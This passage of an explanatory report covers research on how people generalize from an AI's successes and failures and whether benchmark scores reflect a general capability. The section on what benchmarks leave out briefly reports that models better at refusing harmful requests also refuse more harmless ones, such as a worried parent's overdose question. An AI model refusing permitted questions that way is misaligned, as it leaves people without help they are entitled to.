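People use these beliefs to decide which questions to ask a model. A benchmark has a fixed mix of questions p(x), so a model f scores Σ p(x) t(x, f(x)), where t is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In ordinary use, people choose the questions, and their mix h(x | f) depends on what they think the model can do. The model's score is then Σ h(x | f) t(x, f(x)), which can be lower for a model with a higher benchmark score if people ask it more of the questions it gets wrong.

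Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two models. Model A can only answer arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. Model B answers every arithmetic and multivariable calculus question correctly but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user who tries both might correctly conclude that A can only do arithmetic but wrongly conclude that B can do all of mathematics. If the user then gives A only arithmetic questions and gives B equal numbers of all three kinds, A gets every question right and B gets two thirds right.

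Whether B is really the worse model depends on how much harm its errors do. With 100 questions of each kind, A gives 100 right answers and no wrong ones, while B gives 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. A student with an answer key would probably prefer B, but an engineer who can't check the answers would be safer with A.

#### What 18,972 judgments showed

To measure the function, Vafa and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, covering school and professional subjects as well as puzzles that earlier models had done poorly on.

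In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most pairs changed no beliefs. The researchers therefore used an algorithm to pick pairs more likely to have an effect, and collected 18,972 judgments. Because of that selection, the judgments show which inferences people make, but not how often they make them in everyday life.

People's inferences were fairly predictable. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to identify the pairs that would change people's beliefs. Given one pair that did and one that did not, it told them apart about 81% of the time. It predicted, for example, that a correct answer about a sitcom would not affect expectations about arithmetic. It also predicted that wrong answers would change beliefs more often than right ones.

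Vafa and colleagues then asked how well such beliefs match what real models can do. They scored each judgment with

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, and b is the person's belief that it will. The number α is how much more it matters to distrust a wrong answer than to trust a right one. Somebody with a given α should use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. The researchers averaged the scores over 500 sampled pairs of questions and rescaled them so that 1 would be perfect. The table gives four of the eight models they tested.

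| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best at the 50% and 90% thresholds but worst at 99%, which Vafa and colleagues interpret as false confidence. The explanation is plausible, since a model that gets more of the first questions right also raises expectations for those it gets wrong. But the gap is tiny, with GPT-4 at 0.379 and the other seven between 0.381 and 0.392. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the wrong answers, and the figures imply that people would have been a little over 60% confident in those answers whichever model they used. The comparison also relies on BERT's estimates of people's beliefs,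 because the researchers did not ask people about each model.

The survey contains cases of misplaced confidence. Participants who saw a correct economics calculation became more confident about a basic arithmetic question, but Llama-2 (70B) got only the economics question right. The model also correctly tracked who was playing where in a soccer match, then failed a nearly identical problem.

### Success at something hard

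Headline AI achievements usually involve tasks that people find very difficult. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people take success at such tasks as especially strong evidence of an AI's ability.

This inference is sensible when applied to people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strong pupils solve 90% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones, while weak pupils solve 70% and 10%. A teacher initially thinks a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the pupil solves an easy problem, the chance that the pupil is strong rises only to 56%, but solving a hard one instead raises it to 83%. Failure is stronger evidence on an easy problem, where it lowers the chance to 25%, than on a hard one, where it lowers the chance to 36%.

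The inference can go wrong with an AI because it may not find the same things difficult. Dreyfuss and Raux call the mistake *human projection* and write it as

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ · (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) · (true difficulty for the AI).

When λ is 1, a person assumes that an AI struggles with exactly what people struggle with, and when it is 0, the person ignores human difficulty altogether. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a related error, in which people overestimated how closely an AI's choices would resemble human ones.

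#### The mathematics experiment

For the laboratory test, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the percentage of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, while the adults solved 67%. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, so a problem's difficulty for humans barely predicted whether ChatGPT would get it wrong.

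In one experiment, 911 participants predicted ChatGPT's answers and 222 others predicted those of a randomly chosen person. On average, the first group expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems but only 65% of the hardest. Expectations for a person fell about twice as steeply, from 85% to 30%. Part of that difference probably reflects a belief that machines are better at mathematics, because the participants who were most optimistic about other people made predictions much like those about ChatGPT.

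The researchers then told participants whether ChatGPT had solved one particular problem and asked them to revise a prediction about another. After a success, each extra 10 points of difficulty raised the prediction by about 1.6 points, so solving a problem that 87% of adults failed raised it by about 13 points more than solving one that 7% failed. After a failure, the effect was smaller, and failing an easy problem lowered the prediction by about 5 points more than failing a hard one.

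Participants always had to predict the AI's performance on a hard problem. Dreyfuss and Raux acknowledge that seeing it solve another hard problem may have been more persuasive partly because the two problems were alike, and not only because participants inferred a general ability. The experiment also used only school mathematics. Readers who assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI should be very impressed by a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is far harder than any problem in the experiment, but the results do not show whether they would also expect the same model to perform better in medicine.

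#### All or nothing

Projection can also affect which jobs people give to an AI. People who place every worker on a single scale of ability will expect an AI that beats humans at one job to beat them at every job. Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that a manager who fully projects human difficulty will never settle on using AI for only one of two jobs, even when that is the best arrangement. After seeing results from the first job, the manager either extends the AI to both jobs or drops it.

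One experiment used two sets of problems. Humans solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, and the AI solved 66% of each. Participants made 60 practice choices between a human and the AI, saw whether each choice succeeded, and then decided who should do 10 more problems from each set. One group worked with "Morgan", an AI with a name, a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if being typed. Another group worked with the same AI labeled as a black box.

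In a sample of only 117 people, 34% gave the AI both sets when it was presented as Morgan, compared with 15% when it was presented as a black box. The best choice was to use the AI only for the hard set, which 55% did with Morgan and 73% did with the black box. In an earlier sample of 309, people were also less likely to give both sets to the black box than to Morgan, but they were no more likely to make the best choice, apparently because many had misjudged which set was harder. IBM's Watson had a name and spoke its answers on television, so it was presented much more like Morgan than like a black box.

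Using the AI for everything was only a small mistake in this experiment. It would solve an average of 13.2 of the final 20 problems, compared with 14.4 for the best division of work and 10.1 for using only humans. The same habit would be more harmful in a hospital if an AI that was good at a difficult diagnosis were bad at something that nurses find easy and therefore do not think to check.

### One intelligence or several skills

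In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) studied how people generalize from one subject to another. In January 2023, they had 203 Americans answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI.

A third of the participants never saw any true scores. Among them, those who judged an AI expected it to beat them by an average of 3.0 questions out of 12, while those who judged a person expected that person to beat them by only 0.8. The other participants saw the true scores after every set. The researchers had chosen AI models about as accurate on each topic as the human partners, so participants saw similar evidence whether they judged an AI or a person. Even after 16 sets, participants rated the more accurate AIs about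 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate people.

Kelly and colleagues used item response theory to analyze the scores that participants expected. Examiners use this statistical method to separate a candidate's ability from the difficulty of a test. In its simplest form, the number of correct answers depends on a − d, where a is ability and d is difficulty. The researchers compared a version in which the AI has a single ability with one in which it has a separate ability for each topic.

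Assuming separate abilities fitted the participants' estimates better than assuming a single one, so participants noticed some strengths and weaknesses. But they expected an AI's abilities to be much more closely correlated than a person's, although the true correlations were similar. The effect was clearest with the less accurate AIs. After the first round, participants lowered their estimates for all four topics by similar amounts, even though they had been underestimating the AI at mathematics and video games.

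This experiment is closer to credit transfer than the school mathematics experiment because it tests generalization across subjects. But all four topics were multiple-choice trivia, so they are much more alike than a quiz show and cancer care. Only about 68 people judged an AI while seeing its scores, and this was two months after ChatGPT's release, when few people had much experience with language models.

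The results of Kelly and colleagues are compatible with those of Dreyfuss and Raux, who found that people treat AI too much like a human. A person can believe both that an AI will find hard sums harder than easy ones and that an AI that is good at sums will be good at geography. A buyer with both beliefs would be especially impressed by a mathematical proof, because it is so hard and because it would seem to be a sign of ability in everything else.

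### Carrying a belief into the next task

In real products, the same assistant often does several unrelated jobs. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked 240 people to use a simulated assistant for checking grammar, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers wrote its answers in advance so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants did ten problems for each task, with the tasks in random order. For each problem, they could answer it themselves or leave it to the AI. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

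Participants' opinions of the AI at the end of one task predicted their opinions at the start of the next. A final belief 10 points higher went with a starting belief about 3 points higher in the main analysis and 4 points higher in a simpler one. For example, if one person finishes the picture questions believing that the AI is right 80% of the time and another believes 50%, the main analysis predicts that their starting beliefs about travel planning will differ by about 9 points (30 × 0.296). The simpler analysis predicts a difference of about 13 points (30 × 0.432).

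The correlation could arise without any carryover, because some people trust machines more than others do and may give higher estimates in every task. People who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation had starting beliefs 8.4 points higher on average. When Biswas and colleagues compared each person's beliefs only with that person's other beliefs, the effect of a 10-point difference shrank to 0.4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

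That last figure is probably too low. Each person moved to a new task only twice, and an unusually high belief at the start of the middle task tends to raise the belief at its end, which biases this kind of comparison downwards.

The AI's actual accuracy is better evidence of cause, because the researchers randomized the order of the tasks. For each 10 points of accuracy in one task, people's starting beliefs in the next were 0.9 points higher. Somebody who had just seen the AI get 90% of the picture questions right would start about 5 points higher than somebody who had just seen it get 30% of the grammar questions right. This evidence is also imperfect, because the AI was always good at pictures and bad at grammar, and something else about those tasks may have affected people's expectations. Some belief probably carries over, but less than the 3 to 4 points in 10 suggest.

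Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover as irrational, which is too strict if an AI's accuracy in one task gives some information about its accuracy in another.

#### Slow correction

A mistaken starting belief would matter little if people corrected it quickly. Biswas and colleagues compared their participants with a simple rule for learning from evidence. If m is the current belief, n is the number of past observations that a person's first impression is worth, and t counts the answers seen so far, then the next answer should change the belief by

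(result − m) / (n + t),

where the result is 100 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Take somebody who starts at 80% and whose impression is worth seven observations. One wrong answer should lower the belief by 80/8, or 10 points. Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule required, which in this case would leave the person at 75% instead of 70%.

Participants who thought the AI was more accurate also let it answer more often. An inflated first impression could therefore lead people to rely on a poor system for some time, even when they see the correct answer after every attempt, which is much faster feedback than most buyers get.

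### When one failure spreads

Generalization can also count against an AI. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux studied Dewey, a chatbot on the American parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey picks its replies from answers that people have checked, so when it misunderstands a question, it gives good advice about something else. The researchers found pairs of real conversations in which users asked the same question and got equally useless replies, but one reply was a more understandable mistake. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food.

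One experiment showed 905 parents and expectant parents three useful chatbot replies followed by two useless ones. The useless replies were understandable mistakes for one group and stranger mistakes for the other. Confidence in the chatbot's accuracy fell 80% further in the group that saw the stranger mistakes. Afterwards, 39% of that group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Only 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) used the chatbot in the next three weeks, so the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in choices. The experiment varied only the failures, so it does not show how people react to an impressive success.

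Distrust can also spread to systems that had nothing to do with the failure. Biswas and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, *One Bad Apple*, in which people used several algorithms for tasks such as forecasting. When one performed badly, people became less willing to use unrelated ones, seemingly in part because they became less confident that humans and AI could do well together.

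Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis found something similar for moral judgements in *The AI Double Standard* (2024). After seeing one AI do harm, people thought worse of AIs in general. They generalized less from one person's harmful actions to humans in general. The paper also cites earlier work on "algorithmic transference", which found the same asymmetry for ordinary failures.

Buyers who treat AI systems as one group may trust a product because a rival product succeeded, or reject a good one because a rival product failed. But an experience with AI does not always change people's opinions of the whole group. In *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues ran an experiment with 220 people in April 2023, when many had hardly used a chatbot. A short conversation with one changed participants' "local" sentiments about AI but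 not their "global" ones. This may be because a pleasant or dull chat is weaker evidence than a visible failure.

### Why single answers change so little

In the survey by Vafa and colleagues, the answer to one question usually did not change people's expectations about another question chosen at random. Participants in the trivia experiment, however, expected an AI that was good at one subject to be good at others. These findings may seem contradictory, but Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people generalize only between abilities they see as related, such as mathematics and physics. That would explain why an answer about a sitcom did not change expectations about arithmetic, although the trivia experiment found strong perceived links even between art history and video games.

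Another explanation is the amount of evidence. Suppose a man believes intelligence is completely general. He thinks an AI answers either 90% or 60% of questions correctly, whatever the subject, and he considers the two equally likely. He therefore expects it to answer 75% correctly. After one correct answer, he should raise his estimate to 78%, a change so small that he may well not make it. If he sees the AI get 11 out of 12 right, he should raise his estimate to 89% for every subject.

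The same man would appear to generalize very little in a survey about single questions, but very widely in an experiment about whole sets of questions. Wrong answers also affect his estimate more than correct ones, because he already expected the AI to be right most of the time. One mistake should lower his estimate from 75% to 66%, three times as much as one correct answer would raise it.

Headlines usually resemble the sets of questions more than the single questions. A report that a model beat 90% of bar candidates summarizes hundreds of answers. A victory over a world champion is a single result, but readers know it is extremely difficult to achieve. Both should change readers' beliefs much more than one correct answer to a benchmark question.

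### News of a triumph

None of the experiments described here showed people news of an AI success and measured its effect on their trust in a system for another field. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) comes closest. Participants received different messages about what language models are, and the messages affected which mental capacities they thought the models had. A follow-up with 604 people nine months later tested how reliable the effect was and whether the messages also influenced how people used a model's answers when looking for information. A few minutes of framing can evidently change beliefs about AI, but believing a model has feelings or intentions is different from believing it can read a medical scan.

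The participants were also mostly members of the public doing small tasks, often for a few cents per correct answer. A hospital's purchasing committee has more time, can demand evidence from the seller, and may know a good deal about how software fails, so it could be less likely to generalize from a headline. But a committee may also care about the hospital's reputation, as some Chinese hospitals apparently did when they installed DeepSeek, and no experiment with anonymous participants would reveal that pressure.

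In a direct test, researchers would randomly assign hospital managers to read either a report that an AI model had produced a mathematical proof or a report about the same model that mentioned no achievement. Both groups would estimate how many errors the model would make in discharge summaries. The researchers would then show everyone the results of a trial of the model on real summaries and ask for new estimates. If the two groups' estimates then matched, headlines would be a problem mainly for hospitals that buy without a trial.

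## Do scores in one field predict performance in another?

AI models that do well on benchmarks in one subject usually do well in others, as participants in the trivia experiment expected. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how models ranked on 15 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other fields. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 for two in different fields. (A correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically, and 0 means that one ranking doesn't help predict the other.) A model's rank on one benchmark therefore typically predicts its rank in a different field almost as well as its rank on another benchmark in the same field.

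### How researchers find a general factor

A *general factor* is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed one for people in 1904, after finding that scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated. Researchers look for one in AI by treating models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) stresses that this analogy is mathematical, not cognitive.

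Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Some benchmarks are harder than others, so Krakauer converts every score into standard deviations above or below that benchmark's average. If z_ij is the converted score of model i on benchmark j, the next step is to choose weights v_j, whose squares must add up to 1, that make the total

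G_i = Σ_j v_j z_ij

differ as much as possible between models. This total is the first principal component, and G_i is model i's general score. Each of the K converted columns has a variance of 1, so if the total has a variance of λ, it accounts for λ/K of all the variation in the table.

Krakauer analyzed complete scores for 19 models on five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, two levels of mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. A single dimension accounted for 90% of the variation in scores (an eigenvalue of 4.50 out of a possible 5). The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights, so a model's score on this dimension was close to a plain average of its benchmark scores. When people take a set of mental tests, the equivalent dimension typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation.

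A large share is mostly another way of describing high correlations. If every pair of K benchmarks has the correlation r, the share is

[1 + (K − 1) r] / K.

With 12 benchmarks and an average rank correlation of 0.79, that gives 81%. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found a share of 79.4% for a set of benchmarks with those figures. Its data came from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and covered 96 configurations, each a model at one effort setting.

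Other recent estimates are mostly similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%. The figure in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* is only about half, perhaps because its benchmarks were more varied, including video and computer-aided design. Epoch AI also had to fill in missing scores with estimates from similar models.

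Researchers disagree more about whether there are dimensions beyond the first. Zhu found no second factor larger than random data would produce, while *Cost-Efficient Estimation* found up to three components that passed the same kind of check. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to sets of tests that aren't diverse enough.

Epoch AI relies on the general factor for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which resembles the item response theory that Kelly and colleagues applied to trivia. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is roughly

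1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. This lets Epoch AI compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models link their tests. It set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

#### Predicting scores on professional tasks

Buyers care more about paid work than about exam questions. Four of Zhu's 12 benchmarks imitate paid work, including GDPval, a set of professional tasks. Zhu predicted the models' scores on each of these four from their average on the other eleven benchmarks. The average explained 77% of the variation in scores, roughly equivalent to a correlation of 0.88. Using three factors instead of one average raised this to 81%, but the advantage disappeared with some prediction methods.

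Zhu's result is good evidence that benchmark scores carry over to other kinds of task. But the eleven predictors included the other professional benchmarks, so Zhu did not test whether academic scores alone would have predicted equally well. The professional tasks were also benchmarks, and Zhu leaves open whether the scores predict performance on natural work.

### From a correlation to an error rate

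The correlation r between two tests, X and Y, can be used to predict a model's score on Y from its score on X. If the relationship is a straight line and scores follow a bell curve, the best prediction for a model that scores 2 standard deviations above average on X is 2r standard deviations above average on Y. Actual Y scores will scatter around that prediction with a residual spread of √(1 − r²) standard deviations.

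| Correlation | Predicted score on Y | Residual spread | Range for 95% of such models | Chance of a below-average score on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 to 2.8 | 0.4% |
| 0.68 | 1.36 | 0.73 | −0.1 to 2.8 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.95 | −1.3 to 2.5 | 26% |

The middle row treats Epoch AI's median for different fields as an ordinary correlation. With no information about X, the spread would be 1, so a correlation of 0.3 narrows it by only about 5%, while one of 0.8 narrows it by 40%.

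Even from the first row, a hospital can't work out how many mistakes to expect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI models write 90% of discharge summaries without a serious error on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A model 1.6 standard deviations above average would get 98% right and make serious errors in 2 of every 100. If the average were 50% and the standard deviation 10 points, the same model would get 66% right and make serious errors in 34 of every 100. Its rank and the correlation would be the same in both cases. The general factor doesn't reflect the difference either, because calculating it starts with subtracting each benchmark's average.

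The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't solve this problem, since it measures performance relative to other language models. But a hospital that has already tested several models on its own summaries knows the average and spread of their results, so it can use a new model's general score to estimate that model's error rate before testing it.

### Newer and larger models

Part of the correlation between benchmarks comes from progress over time. A model from 2019 is worse than one from 2025 at almost everything, so two benchmarks that include both models will rank them the same way even if the benchmarks test unrelated skills. Epoch AI warns that this inflates some of its own correlations. Model size has a similar effect. Zhu cites work by Ilić and Gignac on 591 models, in which the general factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

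To remove the effect of time, researchers predict each model's score from its release date and analyse only the difference between the predicted and actual scores. When Krakauer did this, the first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu used factor analysis, a related method that includes only the variation benchmarks have in common. The first factor's share of that variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the true fall could plausibly be anything from 0 to 33 percentage points. In both studies most of the general factor remained, so a model that scores better than expected for its release date on one benchmark tends to do so on others too.

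Zhu points out that the adjustment also removes real progress. Whether a buyer should make it depends on which models the buyer is comparing. A law firm replacing a three-year-old model with a new one benefits from everything that has improved since, but the trend over time is irrelevant if the firm is choosing between two models released in the same month.

Medicine may be an exception to the general trend. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared older and newer models with the largest computing budget it tested. Newer models did better on most benchmarks, but on OpenAI's HealthBench the rank correlation with release date was only 0.067. Ignoring ties, that means the newer model did better in about 53% of pairs. One benchmark can't show that medical ability has stopped improving, but a hospital shouldn't assume that a newer model gives better health advice.

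### Choosing among the best models

Buyers usually choose from a few leading models, and correlations between scores in different fields are lower within such a group, an effect psychologists call *range restriction*. Universities have the same problem when they evaluate admissions tests, because they see later results only for the students they admitted. Nearly all of those students had good scores, so the test appears to predict success poorly.

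Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, simulated 1,000 medical-school applicants whose test scores had a correlation of 0.57 with later success. Among the 20% with the best combination of test score and school grades, the correlation was only 0.37. *Selection and academic success of medical students in Hamburg, Germany* reports a correlation of 0.13 among real selected students and an estimate of about 0.31 after correction.

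Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give a standard formula for this correction. Rearranged to go from the whole group to the selected one, it is

r = uρ / √(1 − ρ² + u²ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation among all models, r is the correlation among the leading ones, and u is the spread of the leading models' scores on X divided by the spread of everybody's. If ρ is 0.8 and the leading models have a quarter of the full spread, r is only 0.32.

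If two models are picked at random from the whole range, the one with the higher score on test X will also be better at Y about 80% of the time. For two of the leading models, this falls to about 60%, not much better than tossing a coin. It falls because the leading models' scores on X are so close that other influences on Y matter more, not because the test has become worse. A leading model is still very likely to be above average at Y.

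Zimmermann and colleagues quote the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge a selection exam by how well it ranks the people already selected. Likewise, a low correlation between scores in different fields among the best AI models is poor evidence against a general factor. But the high correlation among all models doesn't help a hospital choose between two of the best.

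Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, analysed more than 40 benchmarks with results up to January 2024. The benchmarks agreed less about models with neighbouring ranks than about models picked at random, and they almost never agreed on the top three. Some of that disagreement is measurement error. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) examined individual questions on five benchmarks and found that each benchmark gave the least information about the models at the top of its range.

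Range restriction also complicates Krakauer's claim that the general factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer suggests that the newer models are more specialized. That may be right, but four models are far too few to show it, and the share could also have fallen because strong models score similarly.

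### What the benchmarks leave out

Researchers can only correlate scores that exist, and most benchmarks use tasks that a computer can mark. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, leaving out any benchmark that needed human graders or more than one exchange with the model. Those limits are reasonable for a large study, but they exclude most of what happens when a doctor questions a patient or a lawyer negotiates.

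Desai and colleagues found that tests of reasoning correlated about as well with tests of knowledge as with each other, which fits the idea of a general factor. But safety benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same thing, such as bias or the refusal of harmful requests, often correlated only weakly with each other. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A hospital could therefore buy a very capable model that refuses to answer a worried parent's question about an overdose, and the model's general score would not have predicted the refusal.

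Having the same format was a better predictor of how closely two benchmarks' results agreed than testing the same concept. Some of the apparent transfer between subjects may therefore come from the tests all being multiple-choice.

### One ability or many investments

Krakauer distinguishes a general factor, which is a statistical pattern, from general intelligence, which would be a cause of that pattern. Epoch AI describes two possible causes that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all.

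The difference matters to a buyer whose task no developer is targeting. In a deep world, a model that improves at mathematics and coding should also improve at reading the handwritten notes of a small rural clinic. In a contingent world, it will improve at reading them only if someone has worked on such notes or similar ones.

Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world in the second principal component of its data. Models that scored high on this component were good at tasks such as operating a computer, but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. However, the component was only borderline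 significant, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Anthropic's models have since produced major mathematical results, which could reflect either broad ability or later investment.

Epoch AI gives early language models as an example closer to the deep world, because training them to predict the next word on ordinary web pages made them better than specialized programs at many language tasks. AlphaGo is its example of the opposite. Today's models are probably somewhere in between. Even in a contingent world, a developer with enough money can keep improving every benchmark at once, so scores may stay correlated without predicting performance on tasks nobody has worked on.

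### Mathematics and factual reliability

Two results from late 2026 show how uneven performance can be. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark (QbitAI, 2026, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*). Two months later, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly in a test of factual knowledge (2026, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*).

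The two figures come from different versions of the model, so they don't prove that one version was both excellent at mathematics and prone to guessing. The 59% is a share of the questions the model couldn't answer correctly, not of all its answers. If it knows the answers to 70 questions in 100, it will guess wrongly on about 18 of the other 30 and decline to answer 12. A second model that knows only 60 answers but guesses on 11% of the rest, the rate Artificial Analysis measured in October for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, will give about 4 wrong answers. A nurse who has no time to check would be safer with the second model, even though it knows less.

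Many benchmarks don't show this difference because they count only correct answers. A wrong answer scores the same as a blank, so guessing is always the best way to raise the score, even though in medicine a wrong dose is much worse than no answer.

Factual reliability is partly linked to general ability. One of Zhu's benchmarks deducts points for false answers, and scores on it correlated positively with scores on all the others. But a model can do well on such a test by knowing a great deal, by rarely guessing, or both. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that, after allowing for the general factor, scores on a common-sense benchmark were negatively related to scores on a truthfulness test.

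#### The advantage of a proof checker

A mathematician can often reject a model's mistakes automatically. If the model writes its proof in Lean, the program accepts the proof only if every step is valid. A laboratory can therefore let a model try hundreds of times and publish an attempt that passes. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 500 attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one valid proof (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). A doctor who received 500 diagnoses of the same quality would have about five correct ones but no program to identify them.

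Mathematicians still have to check that the statement in Lean is the one they meant to prove, but that is a much smaller job than checking thousands of steps. Law has no equivalent of Lean, since two competent judges can read the same contract differently. Developers can also use a checker like Lean in training to reward a model for every proof that passes, but they have no equally reliable way to reward good legal advice.

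Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, in *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024), made a similar argument against DeepMind's claim that its geometry program, AlphaGeometry, was a milestone towards artificial general intelligence. They pointed out that Euclidean geometry is a closed system of axioms, and that logic programs could prove its theorems without a language model. The argument is weaker against the proofs of 2026. They are better evidence of broad ability than AlphaGeometry's were, because Claude, which helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, can also answer questions about medicine and law.

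### Older objections and general models

Mitchell's 2021 critique describes several fallacies behind overconfidence about AI. One is to assume that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum, so that any impressive program counts as a first step towards general intelligence. IBM described Watson as such a step. Mitchell repeats a comparison by the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who likened this reasoning to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

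The objection fits Deep Blue and AlphaGo very well, since neither could attempt a medical question. It fits current models less well, because the same model can take all of Zhu's benchmarks and its results on some predict its results on the others. A buyer now has statistical evidence for a continuum across the tasks on those benchmarks, but not across every task in a hospital.

Mitchell also warns against assuming that whatever is hard for people is hard for machines. In 2021, Mitchell listed carrying on a conversation among the things that are easy for people but hardest for machines. Language models now do this every day, but Dreyfuss and Raux's results with ChatGPT support the warning. A model that can prove a theorem may still make a mistake that a nurse would not expect.

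A third fallacy is to assume that a thing has the ability it is named after. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked programmers who called part of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested that they rename it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince themselves that it understood anything. "General capability" could be renamed in the same way. If it were called "weighted average of 41 benchmark scores", it would still be a good summary of a model's test results, but a hospital would be more likely to ask which benchmarks were included.

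In 2021, Raji and colleagues called it deceptive to present a single benchmark as general purpose. As Desai and colleagues note, they also complained that benchmarks often fail to specify the concept they are meant to measure. Supporters of general claims now have a reasonable reply to the first criticism, because they can look for a common factor in dozens of separate tests instead of needing one dataset to represent everything. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, so a buyer can see where a model's strengths lie.

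If two tests of "reasoning" disagree, one may be faulty, or they may measure different kinds of reasoning. Nobody can tell which without a clearer definition of reasoning. Adding more tests doesn't solve this, and the larger collection may still leave out what the buyer needs.

To find out how far the general factor extends, Epoch AI proposes taking a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure no model has seen it in training, and checking whether scores on it rise with general capability. But outsiders don't know what developers put in their training data. A hospital's recent cases come close to meeting the requirements, because they are unpublished and reflect its own patients and habits. If the hospital tested ten models of varying strength on those cases, it would learn how well general scores predict results there and how many errors each model makes.

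## Trials and audits where the systems are used

A hospital that tests ten models on its own unpublished cases learns how often each model is right when it has the complete record, but not what happens when a parent describes the symptoms or whether a nurse will believe the answer. Finding that out requires testing the model with the people who will use it. Researchers have done this several times in medicine, and others have tested AI on lawyers' questions and on office work.

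### A chatbot and a member of the public

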